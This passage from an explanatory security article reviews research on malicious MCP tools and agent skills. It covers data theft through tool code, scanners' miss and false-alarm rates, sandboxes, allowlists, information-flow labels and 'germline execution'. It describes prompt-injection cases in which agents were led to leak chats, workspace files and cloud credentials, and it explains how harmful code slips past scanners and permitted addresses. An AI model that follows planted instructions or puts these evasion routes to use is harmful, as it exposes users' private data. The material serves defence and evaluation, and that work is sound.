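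Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the malicious tool less often, in 22 of 100 trials, but when it did, it handed over most of the text. The agent had 20 tools to choose from in this test, and Jia and colleagues had found that adding legitimate tools makes the malicious one less likely to be chosen. The longer list, as well as the model, may therefore have lowered the rate. Many real users also have long tool lists, so 22% may be closer to the rate under ordinary conditions than 71%.

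These experiments measured whether the model passes the conversation to the tool. They used no real users' data, and in ContextLeak the tool's code was a harmless stub. Jia and colleagues relied on an earlier study of malicious tool code by Hu, Jia and colleagues for the remaining step, in which the tool sends the data to the attacker.

### Code that the model never sees

Jia and colleagues list three conditions for stealing a conversation through a tool. The agent has to select the tool, it has to pass the private text as an argument, and the tool's code has to send that text to the attacker. A resistant model can prevent the first two by ignoring a misleading description or leaving a suspicious field empty. It can't control the third, because the code runs on the server after the model calls the tool.

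An altered implementation can meet the first two conditions without misleading the model. Users of postmark-mcp wanted the agent to send an email, so the model had no reason to refuse. Claude Fable 5, with its rate of 0.4%, would have made the same call as Amazon Nova Pro, and the attacker would have received the same email.

The Dynatrace experiment could not have shown this, because its attacker could change only the text that reaches the model (descriptions, parameter notes and replies). An organisation that chose its model from the table of success rates would gain real protection against hidden instructions, but it would still need another way to find out what its tools' code does, or to limit what that code can reach.

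## Tests of scanners that look for harmful tool code

An organisation can look for an altered implementation with a scanner, which inspects a tool's code for signs of harm. In *MalTool* (February 2026), Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on thousands of tools. None caught most of the harmful tools without also flagging most of the harmless ones.

### The harm a tool's code can do

Hu and colleagues describe 13 harmful behaviours. Five of them expose private data:

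- The code sends the user's prompt and the agent's earlier calls and replies to the attacker, provided the agent passed that text to the tool.
- It saves the same text in a local file for later theft.
- It reads the files that hold the agent's memory, reference documents or credentials, and sends their contents out.
- It searches the `.env` file for passwords and access keys.
- It uses those credentials to make requests the user never authorised, which may run up costs or exhaust a quota.

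A tool can combine these by saving text in one call and sending the file in another, so that neither call alone completes the theft.

Four more behaviours damage the agent's data or workspace. The code may add false records to the agent's memory, delete files, delete database records or download a program. False records can also threaten privacy, because the agent may later read an attacker's instructions from its memory, which checks on tool definitions don't cover. The last four behaviours make the agent slow or unusable by hogging the processor, hogging the graphics chip, delaying replies or encrypting files.

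Hu and colleagues write that traditional malware usually starts when a user launches it and often breaks in through a software flaw. A harmful tool doesn't need to break in, because the agent calls it as part of a task and it inherits the agent's access to files. This contrast is a little too sharp, since criminals have long hidden malware in programs that people install willingly, but it helps explain why harmful tools are hard to detect. Many legitimate tools also read files and send web requests, and whether a particular request is theft depends on what the user expected the tool to do.

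### The test sets

Hu and colleagues collected 10,573 real tools, all in Python, from three public directories. They built three test sets:

- 1,300 standalone tools that contain only a harmful function, 100 for each behaviour
- 5,727 of the real tools, each with one harmful function added
- the remaining 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 code repositories, as the honest set

The second set most closely resembles an altered implementation because each tool still performs its advertised function. The researchers ran 130 of these tools by hand, and all of them did both their normal job and the harmful action.

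Scanners might do better or worse against real attackers. The added code ran on every call, whereas an attacker can delay it. To steal data remotely, the added code sent it to a separate address, while postmark-mcp used the same email service as the genuine tool, which is harder to tell from normal behaviour. However, the researchers built the tools with addresses on their own machine instead of an attacker's. If those addresses remained during the scans, the code may have looked less suspicious than it would with an unknown domain.

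### Missed tools and false alarms

VirusTotal runs a file through many antivirus programs, and Hu and colleagues counted a tool as caught if any of them flagged it. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup are built for agent tools and use a language model to read code and descriptions.

The table shows the average share of harmful tools that each scanner missed across the 13 behaviours, and the share of honest repositories that it flagged.

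| Scanner | Missed: harmful function alone | Missed: real tool with harm added | Missed: real tool that sends its input to an attacker | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 17% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 63% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 47% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 14% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 66% | 36% |
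| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 9% | 66% |

The agent scanners were not consistently better than the general ones. Bandit missed the fewest altered tools, but much of its apparent success came from flagging so many repositories, including 63% of the benign ones. Hu and colleagues had two people check 200 of the flagged benign tools, and neither found anything malicious.

Semgrep flagged about 1% of the harmful functions on their own and 43% of the real tools altered to contain them. It missed between 56% and 65% of the altered tools for 12 of the 13 harmful behaviours. This suggests that most of its alarms came from the tools' original code.

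Cisco's scanner missed only 14% of the altered tools that sent their input to an attacker and 20% of those that sent local files, with hardly any false alarms. But it missed 90% of those that searched for credentials. This is partly defensible, because legitimate tools also read the `.env` file to find the access key they need. A scanner that flagged every such tool would be unusable.

Hu and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which was highest (81.4%) when they counted a tool as malicious if any of the six scanners flagged it. This figure is misleading because about 86% of the tools in the test were harmful, so a program that called every tool malicious would have scored higher.

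A scanner's results also depend on its setup. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test in which Cisco's scanner read only the tool list a server sends and matched it against fixed patterns, without a language model. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of the other sessions, so its alarms gave essentially no information about whether a session was harmful. Some of the other sessions involved tampered servers whose harmful code stayed dormant, so a few of those alarms may have been right about the server.

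Tests on agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and helper scripts that an agent loads, show the same trade-off. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local version of Cisco's skill scanner caught 6.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, caught 55% and flagged 42%.

### A worked example with 10,000 tools

A scanner's usefulness also depends on what share of the tools are harmful. Suppose an organisation runs Cisco's scanner on 10,000 public tools, 1% of which are harmful, and the scanner performs as it did on Hu and colleagues' altered tools.

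| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tools | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| Honest tools | about 60 | about 9,840 | 9,900 |
| All tools | about 97 | about 9,903 | 10,000 |

About 38% of the 97 alarms are correct, and a small team could check them all. But the scanner also passed 63 harmful tools, so a clean result only lowers the chance that a tool is harmful from 1% to about 0.6%.

Tencent's scanner would also catch about 37 of the harmful tools, but it would flag roughly 3,700 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, which is no better than picking tools at random.

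The false-alarm rate for Cisco's scanner is uncertain because it is based on seven flagged repositories out of 1,147. The number of false alarms in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 120. The example also applies the rate to individual tools, although the researchers measured it on repositories.

The assumed 1% may be too high. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 listed in two community registries in January 2026, or about 0.16%. This is a minimum, because they tested only the 4,287 skills that a first scan had flagged. The rate may also differ for MCP servers. At 0.16%, 10,000 tools would include 16 harmful ones. Cisco's scanner would catch about six of them, and nine out of ten of its alarms would be false.

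### Remote servers and delayed triggers

None of these scanners can read a remote server's code, because the code stays on the operator's machine. Some operators publish their source, but *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that a running server may differ substantially from its registry entry.

A local package can also hide code from a scanner. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main functions from an outside address when it runs, so the operator can change them without updating the package. A scanner may also support only some programming languages. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, two written in Python and seven in JavaScript. The researchers' static analyser caught only the two Python servers, while a second program that ran the servers caught all nine.

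Running a tool and watching what it does is a useful second check. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each of their 4,287 suspicious skills in an isolated container with fake access keys and recorded its network traffic and file access. They called each skill three to five times with different inputs, for at most 60 seconds. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 157 were malicious. In the same study, at most 1.1% of the alarms from any method that used only static analysis were correct.

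A test run can reveal only what the tool does during the test. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a 60-second run misses code that waits longer. Three to five calls would only just have triggered the change in Deadbugz, and Bhatt and colleagues' wallpaper tool, which turns harmful after weeks, would pass any short test. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) cautions that one clean run in a sandbox does not show that a skill is harmless.

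*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes that Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan has to launch a server to inspect it, so code that attacks at start-up runs before the scan finishes. In the study's test on 120 malicious servers, MCP-Scan caught four. Tencent's scanner, which reads source code and configuration files, reliably found harmful launch commands and injected code.

A test run reveals even less about a remote server, because the tester sees only its replies.

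### Surveys of public servers

Several teams have scanned public servers, mostly for flaws that an outsider could exploit. Li and Gao (2025) collected servers from six registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for tools that an attacker could use as a step in stealing data, in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. Kraishan (2026) examined the whole official registry for *Same Name, Different Server*. *Exposed by Design* covers remote servers that were live on the internet.

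| Survey | When | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | 67,057 servers, with a code scan for four of the six registries | 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not stated | 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers | 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) usable in data theft |
| *Exposed by Design* | July 2026 | 640 live remote servers, of which the researchers tested 414 | 68 reportable flaws |
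| Kraishan | August 2026 | 21,643 servers, with code for 14,353 | 11.1% with a serious weakness, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |

These figures do not show how many servers are malicious, because a flaw is usually an honest developer's mistake. Zhao and colleagues' 27.2% covers tools that work as their developers intended, such as those that read outside content, open private files or send data. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page could get an agent to use several of these tools in turn, even if every server is genuine.

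Li and Gao came closest to looking for poisoned definitions, and the result is reassuring. Most of the 18 servers with suspicious descriptions were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about such attacks. Five were apparently honest servers whose descriptions told the model to call another tool. But they searched for typical phrases and attention-grabbing labels, so they would have missed a subtler attack.

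They also found 516 listings that an attacker could take over. Developers had deleted the GitHub accounts behind 212 of them and renamed the accounts behind the other 304, so anyone could register the old names. An attacker who registered one could publish harmful code under a listing that users already trusted.

Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. For command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command, Kraishan judged only 7 of 42 findings correct. The corrected figure of 7.6% takes these rates into account. The hand-checked sample did not include tool poisoning, so the study did not measure the scanner's accuracy for that category.

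Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. About 41% had changed something, such as a description, without changing their identifiers, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Most such changes are probably innocent. Servers that changed in this way had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps partly because larger and older projects change more and give a scanner more code to flag.

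Scan results also go out of date quickly because tools and servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the initial tools by the latest versions. Over 12 weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of the live servers disappeared within three days. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) criticises earlier surveys for relying on a single snapshot, including the 1,360-server study, which gives no collection date.

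### Descriptions written from the code

TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built, does not try to judge whether a tool is harmful. It discards the developer's description and has a language model write a new one from the code:

1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, traces the other functions it uses, and removes code that the tool can never reach.
2. It deletes comments, shortens names in the code to 20 characters and removes promotional words such as "best", since an attacker could use any of these to influence the new description. The model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema.
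3. An agent carries out test tasks, and the system corrects or removes claims that the results contradict. In one case, the model had written that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The test produced an error, so the system dropped the claim.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, with 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the developers' descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The gain is about seven tasks. Half the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have favoured those descriptions. Still, the result suggests that an agent can work without the developers' descriptions. With the cheapest commercial model, each description took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

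They also applied TRUSTDESC to seven published examples of poisoned tools, including Invariant Labs' trivia tool. None of the new descriptions contained the harmful instructions or exaggerated claims. The researchers compared the texts without rerunning the attacks, but a model can't follow an instruction it never receives. If a host used only the generated description, later changes to the developer's text would also have no effect.

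The evidence against a determined attacker is weaker. Ye and colleagues had a model rename functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool look better than an otherwise identical one. The agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers stress that the rate did not trend upward, but an attacker could keep the version that scored 67.4%. With only 12 tools, that score may have been luck.

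TRUSTDESC needs a tool's source code to describe the tool, so Ye and colleagues exclude closed-source and remote tools. They had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those were remote or needed paid accounts.

Ye and colleagues also assume that a tool's code is not openly malicious, reasoning that antivirus programs and code scanners can identify such code before installation. In Hu and colleagues' tests, however, VirusTotal missed 99.7% of the altered tools and Cisco's scanner missed 63%. An accurate summary of postmark-mcp's code might have mentioned the extra blind copy, but Ye and colleagues did not test such a case. Even then, a person or program would have to read the summary and object. Because TRUSTDESC runs the tool to check its claims, harmful code could also cause damage during the check.

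Hu and colleagues suggest that future scanners compare a tool's description with what its code does. TRUSTDESC's approach could help with this comparison, but a mismatch is weak evidence of malice. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) warns that mismatches may come from outdated or incomplete documentation. Of Ye and colleagues' 52 tools, 19 had only minimal descriptions and seven did not describe their arguments at all, so a scanner that flagged every undocumented function would raise many false alarms.

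## Tests of sandboxes and data-flow limits

Since scanners miss so much harmful code, an organisation may do better to let the code run and limit what it can reach. A sandbox around the server restricts the tool's code, so it can contain an altered implementation that nobody has detected. It does little against a poisoned definition, as Invariant Labs said of its trivia tool. To prevent the theft that such a definition can cause, an organisation has to limit either what the agent can run and contact or which data it may pass to which recipient.

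### Where clients run local servers

The MCP project recommends a sandbox for local servers, but several major products leave this to the user.

| Product | Where a local MCP server runs by default | What can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On the user's machine, with the user's full access | A container, virtual machine or sandbox that the user sets up |
| Claude Cowork | On the user's machine, outside the product's virtual machine | Administrators can decide which servers to allow |
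| VS Code | On the user's machine, without a sandbox | A setting for each server, on macOS and Linux only |
| Docker's agent sandboxes | On the user's machine, outside the agent's sandbox | Packaging the server as a container image |
| ToolHive | In a container of its own | The container, from the start |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only the shell commands that the agent runs, so turning it on would not stop a malicious MCP server from reading the user's SSH keys. Anthropic has also released the software behind the sandbox, which can enclose an MCP server, but users have to set this up themselves.

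The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran local servers inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. Anthropic later moved them out. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic post that Willison (2026) praised in May for its unusually full documentation, explains that the servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it updated, and that some needed local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats the servers like any other software a user might install, and gives the same answer to OX Security's complaint about how clients launch servers.

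VS Code automatically approves every tool call to a sandboxed server, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. If whatsapp-mcp had run in such a sandbox, the attacker could still have stolen the chats, and the user would not have seen a confirmation dialog.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which is a good reason to want fewer of them. It also found that the tool's shell sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. But a sandbox can replace a request only when the danger is that the agent will reach something forbidden, so it can't replace a request for the user to confirm that a permitted message is going to the right person.

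Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation describes an arrangement like Cowork's, in which the agent runs inside a sandbox and local servers run outside it. ToolHive, an open-source platform from Stacklok, isolates the servers instead. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) reports that the platform runs each server in a container with a minimal permissions file and no local credentials. Checks on who may call which tool, and logs of those calls, require further setup.

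### Permissions for each server

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, adapted Android's permission system to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server first runs, the user narrows each request to a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder or access to one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that enforces these permissions without requiring changes to the server's code.

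Most existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code and documentation. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers for review. Developers accepted 17, rejected four, were still discussing four and did not respond about the other 71. The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% therefore counts only the 21 decided cases, and the developers who answered may not be typical.

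The team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 96.5% of entries, but agreement is easy because most possible entries don't apply to any given server. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors (23 of 29) were missing permissions, which are safer than extra ones because they make a server stop working rather than give it access it shouldn't have.

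For the security test, Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server to steal SSH keys, which succeeded without AgentBound. When AgentBound blocked its network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted its file access, the server could not read the key. The researchers then tried 14 hostile or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight of them, partly stopped one that combined several attacks, and failed against five.

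The eight included two servers whose code secretly switched to a different web address, and a rug pull that tried to use the server's own access to files. Two of the five failures were flaws in a server's logic, such as a database query that an outsider could manipulate, and two were instructions aimed at the model. The fifth was a time-zone server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. This attack used the same method as the WhatsApp demonstration and got past AgentBound for the same reason: the wallet server contacted only the service it was supposed to.

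Tight permissions on trusted servers can limit what a misled agent does. Bühler and colleagues describe an example in which a poisoned definition tells the agent to overwrite the user's code and send its contents to an outside address. Both steps fail because the file server has read-only access and the web server can open only a documentation site. This protection works only if every tool the agent uses has such limits. A container around an MCP server would not have restricted Cursor's own disk access, which the file theft of April 2025 relied on.

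For four of the tests, the manifests came from honest versions of the servers. An attacker whose tool was malicious from its first release would supply the manifest too, so the user would have to notice that it asked for too much. AgentBound also downloads and installs the server's package before it switches on the network restrictions. A package like mcp-runcommand-server, which connected to its attacker during installation, would run that code inside the container but with the network still open.

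The container slowed the server only slightly, adding roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to its start-up and less than a millisecond to ordinary operations such as reading a file.

### A permitted address as the way out

Network restrictions of this kind use an allowlist, a list of addresses that a program may contact, and block everything else. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher found that an attacker could plant a file in the user's workspace containing hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with that key. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

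Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything a program can do there. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that reads requests to its service and passes on only those carrying the session's own token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The company traced the fault to the filter it had written itself, not to the virtual machine, which had worked as designed.

In that case an outsider misled the model. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026), Aun Yichiet, Alhartomi and colleagues tested whether a tool's own code could leave by the same route. They gave the attacker control of a complete tool release that carried a valid signature from the expected publisher. The tool passed the signature check, and because it did its advertised job, it also passed any test of whether it worked. This has happened with ordinary software too. In 2024, releases of the compression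 tool xz contained a hidden backdoor under a maintainer's genuine signature.

The main target was MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta released as open source in May 2026. It limits the files a tool's process can open, the programs it can start and the addresses it can contact. Its strongest checks use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. MCPGuard-Dynamic can also apply a new policy for each tool call. It is a different project from the MCPGuard survey that misdescribed the WhatsApp demonstration.

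Aun and colleagues wrote strict policies for a session of six calls. The agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to a text-recognition (OCR) service and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog. The researchers planted random marker strings in the confidential documents and counted a leak whenever a marker reached an unauthorised recipient. They ran each tool three times under each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations.

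| What the hidden code did | Leaks in the three configurations without eBPF | Leaks in the four configurations with eBPF |
|---|---|---|
| Sent data straight to an unlisted address | 9 of 9 runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| Kept documents from earlier calls and added them to the next request to the OCR service | 9 of 9 | 12 of 12 |
| Added files that the tool was allowed to read but the call did not need | 9 of 9 | 12 of 12 |
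| Nothing (the honest tool) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |

MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked unlisted addresses as designed, but the OCR service was on the list, and the policy had no rule about which documents could go there. Reapplying the policy for each call didn't help against documents carried over from earlier calls, because the tool's process kept running and kept its memory between calls. The test used only three runs per configuration, but the hidden code behaves the same way every time, so more runs would probably have changed little.

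In a later, larger set of tests, Aun and colleagues had a language model write malicious versions of a note-reading tool and kept the 91 that both worked normally and leaked data when run without restrictions. An allowlist like those AgentBound and MCPGuard-Dynamic enforce stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host.

This result follows almost directly from what an allowlist does. The 78% it stopped reflects the mix of attacks the researchers generated, not the mix that criminals use. Most of the known malicious servers contacted the attacker directly, so an allowlist would have been useful against them, but an attacker who knows that a target uses one has an obvious way to adapt.

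Inspection before use also performed poorly against the 52 malicious releases that the researchers wrote. After they disguised the code, a static scan flagged one of the 52. A test that called each tool three times with decoy data flagged 28 but missed several that waited for a trigger or carried data between calls.

### Labels that follow the data

Limits on an agent's environment can stop some thefts that the model fails to refuse. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included steps to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic points out that the model had little reason to be suspicious because the instructions came from the user, and that only blocking access to the files or the outside address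 would have stopped the theft.

Such a block doesn't help when the agent needs to use the channel, as with WhatsApp. Two 2025 research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, address this with information-flow control, which labels data and keeps it from recipients not cleared for the label. Both label each tool's reply, mainly according to which tool produced it and what information went into the call. In CaMeL, an interpreter runs a plan of tool calls and checks a policy before data moves from one call to the next.

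In the WhatsApp demonstration, the list of chats could have carried a label that allowed only the user to see it. The system would then have blocked the agent from sending the list to the attacker's number, even if the hidden text had misled the model about that number. This protection works without recognising the hidden text, but someone has to write sensible labels and decide who may receive what.

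The method can mislabel a dishonest tool's reply, because a label based on the current call is right only if the reply depends on that call alone. Aun and colleagues ran CaMeL's published interpreter on plans they wrote by hand, with a tool that received a private email in one call and repeated its text in the reply to the next. In both normal and strict mode, CaMeL labelled the second reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient. When the agent tried to send the same email directly, CaMeL refused.

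CaMeL failed only if the person deploying it listed the tool as having no side effects, a label CaMeL does not check. Someone fooled by a signed and working tool might easily list it that way. Aun and colleagues had no FIDES code to run, so their claims about FIDES rest on its published design.

### The invoice and the salary sheet

Aun and colleagues' remedy, germline execution, leaves the hidden code alone and controls which data it receives. The name comes from biologist August Weismann's theory that changes to the body during life do not reach the cells that produce the next generation.

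In their example, the agent calls a text-recognition tool with an invoice and, for reference, a salary sheet. The invoice has the label "finance" and the salary sheet the label "hr" (human resources). The agent may see both. The outside OCR service that the tool uses may see only finance documents. A dishonest tool could copy the salary sheet into its request to that service. The process works as follows:

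1. At installation, the host checks the tool's signature and starts the tool in a process that never receives any user data. This is the germline.
2. When the agent makes the call, a trusted program called the broker looks at the labels and at the destinations that the tool has declared, but not at the contents of the documents. It works out that the OCR service may see the invoice and that the agent may see both documents, so the call needs two copies of the tool.
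3. The broker checks that the germline is still clean and makes the first copy from it. This copy receives the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet. It has no network connection, so it passes its request to the broker, which sends it to the OCR service and hands back the reply. The broker then throws away the copy and its result.
4. The broker makes a second copy, which receives both documents. When this copy tries to contact the OCR service, the broker doesn't send the request. It compares the request with the first copy's and, if they are identical, supplies the reply it recorded earlier. If they differ, it notes the mismatch and returns a placeholder.
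5. The second copy's result goes to the agent, with a label that covers both documents, and the broker discards the copy.

The hidden code runs in both copies, but the first copy doesn't contain the salary sheet and the second can't send it out. The second copy is needed because the result the agent asked for may legitimately draw on both documents.

The same arrangement stops a tool from saving the salary sheet during one call and sending it with an invoice later. Each copy starts from the clean germline, so nothing remains from the earlier call. Legitimate tools that need to keep data between calls, such as a login token, can store it with the broker, which has a separate compartment for each clearance level.

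The broker decides which copies to create from the destinations a tool declares, not the ones it actually contacts, because the choice to contact a service can itself leak data. Aun and colleagues tried a version that created a copy for a service only when the tool first contacted it. A test tool then leaked a secret by either contacting the service or not, one bit per call, and the service recovered all 64 bits in 64 calls. When the copies were fixed in advance, the service recovered none.

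Mismatches between copies are also evidence against a publisher. In the main test, four malicious releases produced mismatches and no honest tools did. Aun and colleagues confirmed three of the four as leaks of protected documents by rerunning the release with only the forbidden items changed. Anyone with the release and the documents can repeat that check. But when a call needs only one copy, there is nothing to compare, so the method often prevents a leak without revealing that the tool attempted one.

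### Results against other defences

The main experiment had 51 attack cases, each repeated three times under six arrangements. The researchers added protections one at a time, so readers can see what each contributed.

| Protection | Attack runs with a detected leak | Share of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and a pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus labels on each reply | 108 | 70.6% |
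| The same, plus limits on files and addresses | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy that holds everything | 9 | 5.9% |
| Germline execution in full | 0 | 0% |

Signatures alone left most of the attacks working, as expected when the attacker has signed the tool. Adding labels stopped only six more leaks, which equals the number of signature-only runs in which the agent forwarded protected text without help from the hidden code. Labels of this kind control what the agent does with a tool's reply, but most of the tools in this test sent the data out themselves.

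Much of the gain came from two fairly ordinary measures, limiting which files and addresses a tool could reach and restarting it for each call. Restarting took roughly 100 to 290 milliseconds per call in the speed tests, which is short compared with the time a model takes to answer. A client could restart tools without any labels on documents, although tools that keep information in memory would lose it. The remaining attacks mostly mixed documents within one call or passed data between two servers.

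Germline execution took 10 to 49 milliseconds when a call needed only one copy, which was faster than restarting. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, about the same as a restart. In the honest session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy, but a workplace with more complicated permissions might need several copies more often.

The protection seems to have had little effect on ordinary use. Aun and colleagues made 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changing the servers' code, and the replies matched those of the unprotected servers except for the current time. Median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. In a separate test, a language model chose every tool call itself and completed all seven tasks, with no detected leak from any of five malicious releases. The median task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the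 other protections.

### What the guarantee assumes

Aun and colleagues prove mathematically that a destination can't receive the contents of an item it isn't cleared for, whatever the tool's code does. The proof holds only if the broker and the operating system work correctly, the germline contains no user data, and several other conditions are met.

The scheme works only if the labels are correct. If someone wrongly labels the salary sheet "finance", the OCR service will receive it. The scheme's main burden, which CaMeL and FIDES share, is writing labels and clearances for all of an organisation's documents.

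The proof also treats a call's ordinary arguments as public, so secret content must be passed as a separate, labelled item. In a normal MCP call, the text of a message to Anna is an ordinary argument, and a host would have to convert such text into labelled items before the guarantee covered it.

The proof does not cover timing. A copy that holds a secret can vary how long it runs or how heavily it loads the machine, and another copy might detect the pattern. When copies ran at the same time, the researchers measured 38 to 48 bits a second leaking this way. Running the copies one after another reduced the leak to at most 0.61 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a 128-bit key would take at least three and a half minutes of running time, which is slow but possible for an attacker whose tool is used daily.

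The researchers wrote the 51 attack cases, and a language model wrote the 91 variants at their direction, so neither set is an independent sample of what attackers do. The 153 runs are three repetitions of the same 51 cases. The detector looked for the markers only in plain text and several common encodings, so it would have missed data that a tool had encrypted. The proof covers encrypted data too, so this gap weakens the experiment more than the guarantee.

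Remote tools get weaker protection because nobody can make a clean copy of a program on someone else's computer. Instead, the broker labels a remote service's reply as if it may contain anything the service was ever allowed to see. In one test, this stopped a remote tool that had leaked two markers under ordinary labels. It also blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

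### The blind copy in postmark-mcp

The blind copy in postmark-mcp also travelled through a service the tool was meant to use. Unlike the OCR service, which received a salary sheet it had no right to see, Postmark's service was entitled to the whole email because it needs it for delivery. The fault was in the extra recipient the tool added.

AgentBound or MCPGuard-Dynamic would have kept the server away from the user's other files and from unlisted addresses, but neither would have stopped the blind copy, because the server contacted only Postmark. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES apply to what the agent sends, and the agent's call named only the correct recipient.

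Germline execution would probably have missed it as well. Aun and colleagues define a destination as a host, including every function it offers, so a copy cleared to send the email to Postmark would send it with the extra address attached. If the call needed a second copy, that copy would make the same request, and the broker would find no mismatch. The researchers acknowledge in general terms that their method controls which data a request carries but does not check whether anyone wanted the request. They leave harmful commands to a permitted service to other defences.

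Anthropic's repair to Cowork suggests a defense that would work. A proxy could compare the recipients in each request to Postmark with those in the agent's call, and reject the request if it includes anyone the agent did not name. Under germline execution, the broker already sends every request on the tool's behalf, so it would be a natural place for this check. But someone would have to write and maintain a separate check for each service. That is manageable for email, which lists recipients in a few known fields. It would be harder for a service such as a shared document editor, which may offer many ways to give an outsider access.
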